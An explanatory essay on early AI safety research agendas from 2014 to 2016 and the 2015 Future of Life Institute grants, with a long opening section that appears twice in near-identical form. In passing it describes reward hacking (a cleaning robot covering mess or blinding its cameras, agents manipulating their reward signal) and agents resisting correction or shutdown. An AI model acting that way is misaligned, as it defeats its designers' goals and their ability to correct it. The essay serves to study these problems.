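# Early Research Agendas for AI Safety and How They Developed: Explanation, Preference Learning and Societal Impacts

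## What the early research agendas asked for

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of wrong goals. One part of it, alignment, aims to make a system's behaviour and goals match what people intend or value. Individual researchers had raised such questions for decades before three groups wrote research agendas between late 2014 and mid-2016. These documents list the problems a field should work on and give reasons why they matter. The lists differ a good deal, mostly because the groups disagreed about where to start.

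### Some basic terms

Most current AI systems are trained models. A programmer sets up a program with many adjustable numerical settings and runs it on many examples. After each batch, a computer adjusts the settings to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. No one writes the rules the model uses to tell, for example, a cat from a dog, and the model can work without anyone understanding its final settings, which is why explaining its decisions is a research problem. A language model is a trained model that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. With enough training text, it can write, translate and answer questions. The chat assistants of the 2020s are language models with further training.

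Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system, called an agent, observes its situation, acts and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The rule that assigns the reward to each situation or action is called the reward function. For chess the rule is easy to write, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. For a household robot, somebody has to express "a good result" as a formula, and the agent will pursue whatever the formula rewards, including outcomes that the person who wrote it never thought of.

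### From Asilomar to Puerto Rico

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of computer scientists to think about the effects of their work on society. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University co-chaired the panel. It held its main meeting at Asilomar in California, partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

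Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the group considering the long term was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers might one day design computers more intelligent than themselves. The group suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were, but it still thought research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile. A second group, on shorter-term problems, discussed privacy, criminal uses of AI and the hand-over between automated reasoning and human control. In connection with the hand-over, it recommended work on machines that could better explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. A third group considered law and ethics, including who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw.

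In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of conference slides from January 2015, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed perceptual input, while actual robots could hardly see or hear. Now those methods had real input to work with. Selman added that his colleagues had no consensus on what to do about it. The biologists of 1975 could contain or ban particular experiments, but face recognition and autonomous driving were already spreading as general techniques.

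He gave that talk in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, had gathered AI researchers from universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme. The conference ran from 2 to 5 January and admitted no journalists. Three founders of the AI company DeepMind sat on the organising committee, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, paid part of the cost. After the overview talks, the first full session covered how to gain AI's economic benefits while limiting harm to the labour market. The other sessions covered when human-level AI might arrive, whether an intelligence explosion was plausible, and the law and ethics of autonomous systems.

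The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, followed the same month and drew over 8,000 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter is only a few paragraphs long. The signatories agreed that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that people could start on it at once. These claims were broad enough that both the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and the co-founder of an institute devoted to the dangers of superintelligence could sign. The number of signatures therefore shows that the subject had become respectable, but not how many signatories supported any particular line of research. The organisers attached a longer document that discusses specific lines of research.

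### The "Research Priorities"

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divided the work into short-term and long-term research. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute.

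The short-term half of Russell and colleagues' agenda put economics before law and computer science. They first asked when, and in what order, machines would take over various jobs, and what would happen to the wages of less skilled, creative and information workers. They feared that automation might push incomes towards a power law, in which a very small group holds a large part of the total, and that the resulting disparity might fall along lines of race, class and gender. They then turned to market disruption, since systems that learn to predict human behaviour could upset finance and insurance. The policies they suggested studying ranged from apprenticeships and infrastructure projects to a basic income and changes to tax and the minimum wage. Because unemployment is closely associated with unhappiness, they also wanted to know what determines whether groups that don't need to work, such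 as aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of present-day Qatar, flourish. Finally, they asked for better economic measures, because GDP per head may misstate the gains and losses of a heavily automated economy.

The Institute's longer companion list, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, contains more questions that an economist could answer, such as how long displaced workers took to find new jobs in earlier waves of automation, and whether anyone can predict the automation of an industry 20 years ahead or only six months ahead.

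The paper's leading example under law and ethics is the self-driving car. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits. The paper also covers autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists. It proposes criteria for judging AI policies, such as whether authorities could verify compliance and whether the rules could adapt as circumstances changed.

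The computer science part has four problems, each with a question attached:

- Verification: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security: how can developers stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system?
- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Verification does not guarantee validity. A proof about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the agent can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirements. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second failure with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Here ψ should have specified a clean floor instead of the amount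 of dirt collected. A further proof would not catch the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to check ψ.

The long-term half of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" concerns systems that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The paper gave no date for them but argued that a non-negligible chance of building them justified a modest investment, as with home insurance. It also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

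The same four problems return in this half, which discusses preferences under validity. Writing down everything people want is impractical for a system that acts across many domains. Russell and colleagues compare it to turning an entire body of law into a formula, when lawmakers rely on judges to fill the gaps with common sense and background values. In reinforcement learning, a capable enough agent may also manipulate its own reward signal. This is a version of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimises it. The system could instead infer people's preferences through inverse reinforcement learning, which observes a rational or nearly rational actor and works out the reward function that would explain its behaviour. The proposal takes up only a few sentences, and most of its difficulty comes from actors being only nearly rational.

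Neither the document nor the contents of the companion list has a heading for explaining decisions to people. The idea was hardly new to the organisers, since the AAAI panel had asked for it in 2009 and two of them had chaired that panel. It entered the programme through the grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded later in 2015. One of these, *Explanations for Complex AI Systems*, was a recommended grant of $200,000 to Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted autopilots, medical assistants and service robots to show people their internal state.

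### Two rival lists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had already published a much narrower agenda. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) was about machines smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. It set three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

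Soares and Fallenstein used chess to argue for starting with theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. Claude Shannon answered that objection in 1950 by describing chess as a tree of possible moves that a program can search backwards. No machine can build the full tree, but programmers need the idea of it to see why their shortcuts ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent theory for general intelligence before anyone built such a system, because testing alone would not reveal what a very capable system might do outside the test. Their example was an evolutionary algorithm, set to produce an oscillator, that turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

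Four of their six topics concern reliable reasoning:

- realistic world models, or how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself;
- decision theory, in particular what it means to say what would happen if an agent did something that it will not in fact do;
- logical uncertainty, the position of a reasoner who knows all the rules but cannot compute all their consequences;
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, which asks how an agent can have justified trust in a successor smarter than itself.

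The fifth topic is corrigibility, the property of an agent that has no incentive to resist correction or shutdown. The sixth is value learning, which "Research Priorities" also covers. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a training set that labels scenes of happy people "good" and scenes of suffering "bad". The simplest rule that fits those labels may be that people value human-shaped things with happy expressions, and a system that learned this rule might build animatronic figures. They conclude that a learner has to notice ambiguities in its examples and ask its operators about them. They consider inverse reinforcement learning a good start that leaves many questions unanswered.

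Soares and Fallenstein said they chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few people were studying, that bore on alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to an early smart machine. They left out program verification, though they thought it crucial, because an active community was already working on it. Their topics did not include jobs, wages or explanations for users.

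In June 2016, machine learning researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a third list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper covers only accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had a task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts them by where the design process goes wrong and uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example throughout.

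- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster, and its reward function contains nothing about vases.
- Reward hacking: given a reward for seeing no mess, the robot switches off its cameras or covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but its designers cannot have it ask a person about every object.
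- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but must never try a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: methods that the robot learned on a factory floor may do damage in an office, and the robot may be confident all the same.

This list appealed to researchers because they could start work on it quickly. For example, an obvious way to limit side effects is to penalize an agent for changing the environment, measured as the distance between the present state and the starting state. But an agent with that penalty would also try to stop other people from changing anything. A better version compares the present course with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for changes that were coming anyway. This version also fails if the agent is a robot carrying a heavy box when it "does nothing". A student can test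 all of these penalties in a small simulated world.

Amodei and colleagues defended their narrow focus. Public discussion of AI accidents had centered on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, but they thought the argument did not need such scenarios, which tended to make it speculative and imprecise. They expected the practical problems to grow as systems became more autonomous. They also remarked that MIRI's work was more philosophical and had little application to modern machine learning. In 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, closer to machine learning, and split its time between the two. MIRI did not dispute that its earlier work differed in this way. It described the choice as whether to start with the long-term problems that people understand least or with those that apply best to present systems. The new agenda also touched on explanation through "informed oversight",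 which covers systems transparent enough for an operator to understand the reasons behind an action.

The two rules make sense of what each list kept and dropped.

| List | Explaining decisions | Learning preferences | Economic effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | No heading | A proposal under long-term validity | First heading of the short-term half |
| Soares and Fallenstein | Not a topic | One of six topics | Not a topic |
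| Amodei and colleagues | One line among related problems | One possible approach to side effects | One line among related problems |

Amodei and colleagues (2016) left out transparency and the economic and social consequences of machine learning to keep their paper to one subject, but they wrote that work on these topics had "both urgency and great promise". The works they cited under transparency include two by Chris Olah, one of the paper's two lead authors. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) compared the agendas in *AGI Safety Literature Review* and found that only the Future of Life Institute's was broad enough to cover societal consequences.

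The early agendas largely left out the question of whose preferences count. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that neither MIRI's 2014 list nor "Concrete Problems" directly addresses systems that serve several stakeholders. Soares and Fallenstein did raise the question in a footnote, saying that a system might learn the preferences of its operators, of all humans or of all sapient creatures, and that value learning needed a solution in any case. That is reasonable, but a method that works for one operator may not help when two people want opposite things.

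### Accidents with social causes

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, made a related criticism of "Concrete Problems". In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), they took three of the five problems, found real cases that fitted each definition, and examined what had gone wrong.

For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, whose makers test them on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that managers could check on their operators afterwards but rarely did, and attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the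 driver could have overridden the car at any moment, but he had come to rely on it too much to be ready to do so.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was Netflix, which released customer data for a contest to improve its recommendations and was sued over privacy. The company gained from what harmed its customers, so calling the harm an unforeseen side effect misses the conflict of interest. Their example for scalable oversight was a cancer adviser that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston built with IBM's Watson system for $62 million. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained it on guidelines and journal articles. The system could not adapt when results from a handful of patients changed the treatment of lung cancer, and the hospital closed the programme before any doctor had used it to treat a patient.

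Raji and Dobbe picked their cases to fit the definitions, and all of them predate modern chat assistants, so the cases show that social causes can be decisive but not how often they are. The Uber crash also had a technical cause that belongs on the original list. A car that registered its own uncertainty and braked might have saved the woman's life, and engineers can work on that without first reforming a company. The criticism is strongest on oversight. Researchers who study how to make scarce human supervision go further assume that the supervisor is paying attention, but at Uber hardly anyone carried out the supervision that existed, and a better technique would not have changed that. The narrow problems still seem to me worth studying on their own, provided that somebody else takes up the topics the agendas left out.

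## What the early research agendas asked for

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues the wrong goals. It includes alignment, the work of making a system's behaviour and goals match what people intend or value. Individual researchers had raised these problems for decades. Between late 2014 and mid-2016, three groups wrote research agendas, documents that list the problems a field should work on and argue for their importance. Their lists differ a good deal, mostly because the groups disagreed about where to start.

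### Some basic terms

Most current AI systems are trained models. A programmer sets up a program with a large number of adjustable numerical settings and runs it on many examples. After each batch, a computer adjusts the settings so that the outputs come closer to the right answers. Explaining a model's decisions is a research problem because nobody writes out the rules it uses to, for example, tell a cat from a dog, and nobody has to understand the final settings for it to work. A language model is a trained model that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. After training on enough text, it can write, translate and answer questions. The chat assistants of the 2020s are language models with further training.

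Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system, called an agent, observes its situation, acts and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that assigns this number to each situation or action, so it defines what the agent pursues. The rule is easy to write for chess, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. For a household robot, somebody has to express "a good result" as a formula, and the agent will pursue whatever the formula rewards, including outcomes its author never thought of.

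### From Asilomar to Puerto Rico

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of computer scientists to think about the effects of their work on society. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University co-chaired the panel. They held its main meeting at Asilomar in California, partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA.

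Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the group considering the long term was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", the idea that computers might one day design computers more intelligent than themselves. The group suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were, but still thought research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile. A second group, on shorter-term problems, discussed privacy, malicious uses of AI and the hand-over between automated reasoning and human control, for which it recommended work on machines that could better explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. A third group discussed law and ethics, including who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw.

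In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of conference slides from January 2015, Selman recalled that the panel five years earlier had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. A good fraction of AI researchers now felt differently, he said, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed perceptual input, but until then robots could hardly see or hear well enough to supply it. Selman added that his colleagues did not agree on what to do about it. The biologists of 1975 could contain or ban particular experiments, but nobody could easily restrict general techniques such as face recognition.

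He prepared those slides for a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, brought together AI researchers from universities and companies with economists, lawyers and philosophers. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the meeting ran from 2 to 5 January and admitted no journalists. Three founders of the AI company DeepMind sat on the organising committee, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, was among the funders. After the overview talks, the first full session was about how to gain AI's economic benefits while limiting harm to the labour market. The other sessions covered when human-level AI might arrive, whether an intelligence explosion was plausible, and the law and ethics of autonomous systems.

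An open letter followed the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It drew over 8,000 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In a few paragraphs, it said that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that people could start on it at once. These claims were general enough for both the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and the co-founder of an institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence to sign. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that the subject had become respectable, but not that the signatories cared for any particular line of work. Specific lines of work appear in the longer document that the organisers attached to the letter.

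### The "Research Priorities"

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divided the research into a short-term and a long-term half. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute.

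Russell and colleagues begin the short-term half of their agenda with economics, before law and computer science. They first ask when, and in what order, machines will take over various jobs, and what will happen to the wages of less skilled, creative and information workers. They fear that automation might push incomes towards a power law, a distribution in which a very small group holds a large part of the total, and that the resulting disparity might fall along lines of race, class and gender. They then turn to market disruption, since systems that learn to predict human behaviour could upset finance and insurance. They also propose studying policies ranging from apprenticeships and infrastructure projects to changes in tax, the minimum wage and a basic income. Because unemployment is closely linked to unhappiness, they ask what determines whether groups that do not need to work flourish,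 citing aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of present-day Qatar. Finally, they call for better economic measures, because GDP per head may misstate the gains and losses of a heavily automated economy.

The Institute's longer companion list, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, contains more questions that an economist could answer. They include how long displaced workers took to find new jobs in earlier waves of automation, and whether anyone can foresee an industry's automation 20 years ahead or only six months ahead.

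The agenda's leading example under law and ethics was the self-driving car. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits. The agenda also covered autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists. It proposed criteria for judging AI policies, such as whether authorities could verify compliance and whether the rules could adapt as circumstances changed.

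The computer science part has four problems, each with its own question:

- Verification: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security: how can developers stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system?
- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

The difference between verification and validity matters most for what came later. A proof about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the agent can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirements. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second failure with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Here ψ was about how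 much dirt the robot collected, when it should have been about how clean the floor was. Another proof would not catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

The long-term half of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" concerns systems that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It gives no date for them, but argues that a non-negligible chance of such systems justifies a modest investment in research, much as the chance of a fire justifies home insurance. It also recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

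The same four problems return in this half, which discusses preferences under validity. Writing down everything people want may not be practical for a system that acts across many domains. Russell and colleagues give the example of turning an entire body of law into a formula, when lawmakers count on people to apply the law flexibly and with shared background values. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a capable enough agent may manipulate its own reward signal. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimises it. One way out is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system watches a rational or nearly rational actor and infers the reward function that would explain its behaviour. The proposal takes up only a few sentences, and much of its difficulty comes from the actor being only nearly rational.

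Neither the document nor the contents of the companion list has a heading for explaining decisions to people. The idea was not new to the conference organisers, since two of them had chaired the AAAI panel that asked for it in 2009. It entered the programme through grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded later in 2015. Under one of these, *Explanations for Complex AI Systems*, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University set out to make autopilots, medical assistants and service robots show their internal state to the people who rely on them.

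### Two rival lists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had already published a much narrower agenda. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) is about machines that outdo the best human minds in practically every field. It sets out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

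Soares and Fallenstein used chess to argue for starting with theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could play by describing chess as a tree of possible moves, through which a program can search and backtrack. No machine can build the full tree, but programmers need the idea of it to see why their shortcuts ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent theory for general intelligence before anyone built such a system, because testing alone would not reveal what a very capable system might do outside the test. Their example was an evolutionary algorithm whose task was to produce an oscillator. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

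Four of their six topics concern reliable reasoning:

- realistic world models, or how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself;
- decision theory, in particular what it means to say what would happen if an agent did something that it will not in fact do;
- logical uncertainty, the position of a reasoner who knows all the rules but cannot compute all their consequences;
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, which is reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner.

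The fifth topic is corrigibility, which means that an agent has no incentive to resist correction or shutdown. The sixth is value learning, a topic the agenda shares with the "Research Priorities". Soares and Fallenstein imagine a training set that labels scenes of happy people "good" and scenes of suffering "bad". The simplest rule that fits those labels may be that people value human-shaped things with happy expressions, and a system that learned this rule might build animatronic figures. They concluded that a learner has to notice ambiguities in its examples and ask its operators about them. They considered inverse reinforcement learning a good start that left many questions unanswered.

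They said they chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few people were studying, that concerned alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely hand over to an early smart machine. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because an active community was already working on it. Their topics did not include jobs, wages or explanations for users.

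A third list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), came from machine learning researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley in June 2016. It covered only accidents, which it defined as cases where a designer had a task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorted these by where the design process goes wrong and used one imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example throughout.

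- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster, and its reward function contains nothing about vases.
- Reward hacking: if the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision or cover the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but must never try a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
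- Distributional shift: methods that the robot learned on a factory floor may do damage in an office, and the robot may be confident all the same.

This list appealed to researchers because they could start work on it quickly. For example, the obvious remedy for side effects is to penalize an agent for changing the environment, measured as the distance between the present state and the starting state. But an agent with that penalty would also try to stop other people from changing anything. A better version compares the results of the agent's actions with what would have happened had it done nothing, so it isn't penalized for changes that were coming anyway. That fails too if doing nothing is harmful, as when a robot carrying a heavy box could drop it. A student can test all of these penalties in a small simulated world.

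Amodei and colleagues defended their narrow focus on practical problems. Public discussion of AI accidents had dwelt on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, but they thought such scenarios were unnecessary to the argument and likely to make it speculative and imprecise. They expected the practical problems to grow as systems became more autonomous. They also said that MIRI's work was more philosophical and had little application to modern machine learning.

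In 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, closer to machine learning, and split its time between the two. It contrasted two ways of choosing where to start, either with the long-term problems that people understand least or with those that apply best to present systems. The new agenda also covered explanation indirectly, through "informed oversight", which concerns systems transparent enough for an operator to understand the reasons behind an action.

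The table sets the three lists against the subjects that the Institute's 2015 grants covered.

| List | Explaining decisions | Learning preferences | Economic effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | No heading | A proposal under long-term validity | First heading of the short-term half |
| Soares and Fallenstein | Not a topic | One of six topics | Not a topic |
| Amodei and colleagues | One line among related problems | One possible approach to side effects | One line among related problems |

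The single lines in the bottom row are favorable. Amodei and colleagues wrote that work on these related problems had "both urgency and great promise", and under transparency they cited two works by Chris Olah, one of the paper's two lead authors. They set the topics aside to keep their paper to one subject. Still, Everitt, Lea and Hutter compared the agendas two years later in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) and found that only the Future of Life Institute's was broad enough to cover societal consequences.

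*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that neither MIRI's 2014 list nor "Concrete Problems" directly addresses systems that serve several stakeholders. In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein allowed that a system might learn the preferences of its operators, of all humans or of all sapient creatures, and held that value learning needed a solution in any case. That is reasonable, but a method that works for one operator may not help when two people want opposite things.

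### Accidents with social causes

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, of New York University's AI Now Institute, made a related criticism of "Concrete Problems". Their *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examined what had gone wrong in real cases that fitted the definitions of three of the five problems.

They chose self-driving cars, which are tested on public roads by their makers, as the example for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator in the car was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did, and it named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car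 but had come to rely on it too much to be ready.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was Netflix, which was sued for exposing customers' private records in a contest to improve its recommendations. The company stood to gain from what harmed its customers, so calling the harm an unforeseen side effect leaves out the conflict of interest. For scalable oversight, they used a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson system, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles. The system could not adapt when results from a handful of patients changed the treatment of lung cancer, and the programme closed before any doctor had used it to treat a patient.

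Raji and Dobbe's cases show that social causes can be decisive, but not how often they are, because the cases were picked to fit the definitions and all predate modern chat assistants. The Uber crash also had a technical cause that belongs on the original list. A car that detected its own uncertainty and braked might have saved the woman's life, and engineers can work on that without first reforming a company. The criticism of the narrow approach is strongest on oversight. Researchers who study how to make scarce human supervision go further assume that the supervisor is watching. Uber had supervision in place, but hardly anyone carried it out, and a better technique would not have changed that.

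By the end of 2015, three research directions from these years had grant funding, and people are still working on all of them in 2026. The first, explanation, has since divided into explainable AI, which gives a person a reason for a particular machine decision, and interpretability, which studies what a model computes internally and serves mostly developers and auditors. The second, preference learning, uses people's behaviour, choices or judgements to estimate what they want. The third, societal impact, began with jobs and wages and grew to include AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions, company rules and agreements that steer how people build and use AI.

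## What the 2015 grants paid for and produced

Soon after the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute invited proposals in the first half of 2015 and published the "Research Priorities" alongside the invitation. Nearly 300 applied, and that summer the institute announced 37 winning teams.

### How the panel shared out the money

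Published totals for this round differ. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* puts the awards at about $7 million, with another $4 million set aside for the areas that prove most promising. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* gives "nearly $7m". A later Future of Life Institute programme page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

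Two contributions account for the higher figure. The institute could spend at most $6 million of Musk's gift on this round, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000. The institute gives no reason for the lower figure. The sums it announced were recommendations, and it paid most multi-year grants one year at a time, so any project that stopped early would have cost less than planned. That could explain the difference, but it is a guess.

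Open Philanthropy joined in because it thought $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who became a lead author of "Concrete Problems" a year later. Amodei also sat on the institute's review panel, where he argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, without being certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

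The conditions on the money also affected who won. Musk's gift had to be paid out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so the institute would have struggled to spend the full amount if it funded any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's contribution removed that obstacle. Finalists also heard that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and several considered withdrawing. Open Philanthropy suspected that the round had lost some strong proposals from leading institutions because of this advice, and that the advice partly explained why there was so little on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The language models of the 2020s are built with deep learning, so the round funded relatively little research on the kind of system safety researchers would soon be working on.

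### What the money bought

Kumar (2016) recorded the panel's recommended sums in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* and in companion pages on Stuart Russell, Percy Liang, Owain Evans, Manuela Veloso, Long Ouyang, Michael Webb, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace.

| Recipient | Subject | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A centre for AI policy, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Machines that learn what people value | $342,727 |
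| Percy Liang, Stanford | Systems that notice when they are out of their depth | $255,160 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Inferring values from imperfect human behaviour | $227,212 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Robots that explain their actions | $200,000 |
| Long Ouyang, Stanford | Programming by giving examples | $99,750 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Tax and subsidy policy on the way to full automation | $76,318 |
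| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Oversight when the human operator is absent | $50,000 |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts, a project on AI forecasting | $49,310 |

The "Research Priorities" opened with jobs and wages, but most of the money went elsewhere. Webb's grant and a $69,000 grant to Moshe Vardi of Rice University, for a one-day summit in Washington on the future of work, came to about 2% of the round. The three preference projects, by Russell, Evans and Christiano, received about $620,000. Bostrom's policy centre received more than the grants for explanation, preferences and jobs combined. The small share for economics may reflect the low cost of the research rather than a lack of interest from the panel. Webb wanted to know how a government could tax a shrinking workforce without discouraging the effort that progress depends on, and one doctoral student can study that without a laboratory.

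The other grants covered agent design, law, weapons and finance. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI planned to build small formal models of agents that do not resist correction. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, wanted systems that behave cautiously around "unknown unknowns", things their designers never anticipated. Peter Asaro studied who should be liable when an autonomous system does harm, and Heather Roff studied how to keep weapons under meaningful human control. One team looked for ways in which trading algorithms could destabilise financial markets.

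The three preference projects had the same aim but focused on different obstacles. Russell's team worried that a machine might mistake human limits for human wishes. For example, it might conclude that people don't mind cancer because nobody has cured it. The team planned to extend inverse reinforcement learning into a cooperative game between a person and a machine. Evans was concerned with outright mistakes. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best available way to get what they want, but people procrastinate, act on impulse and plan worse routes than Google Maps does.

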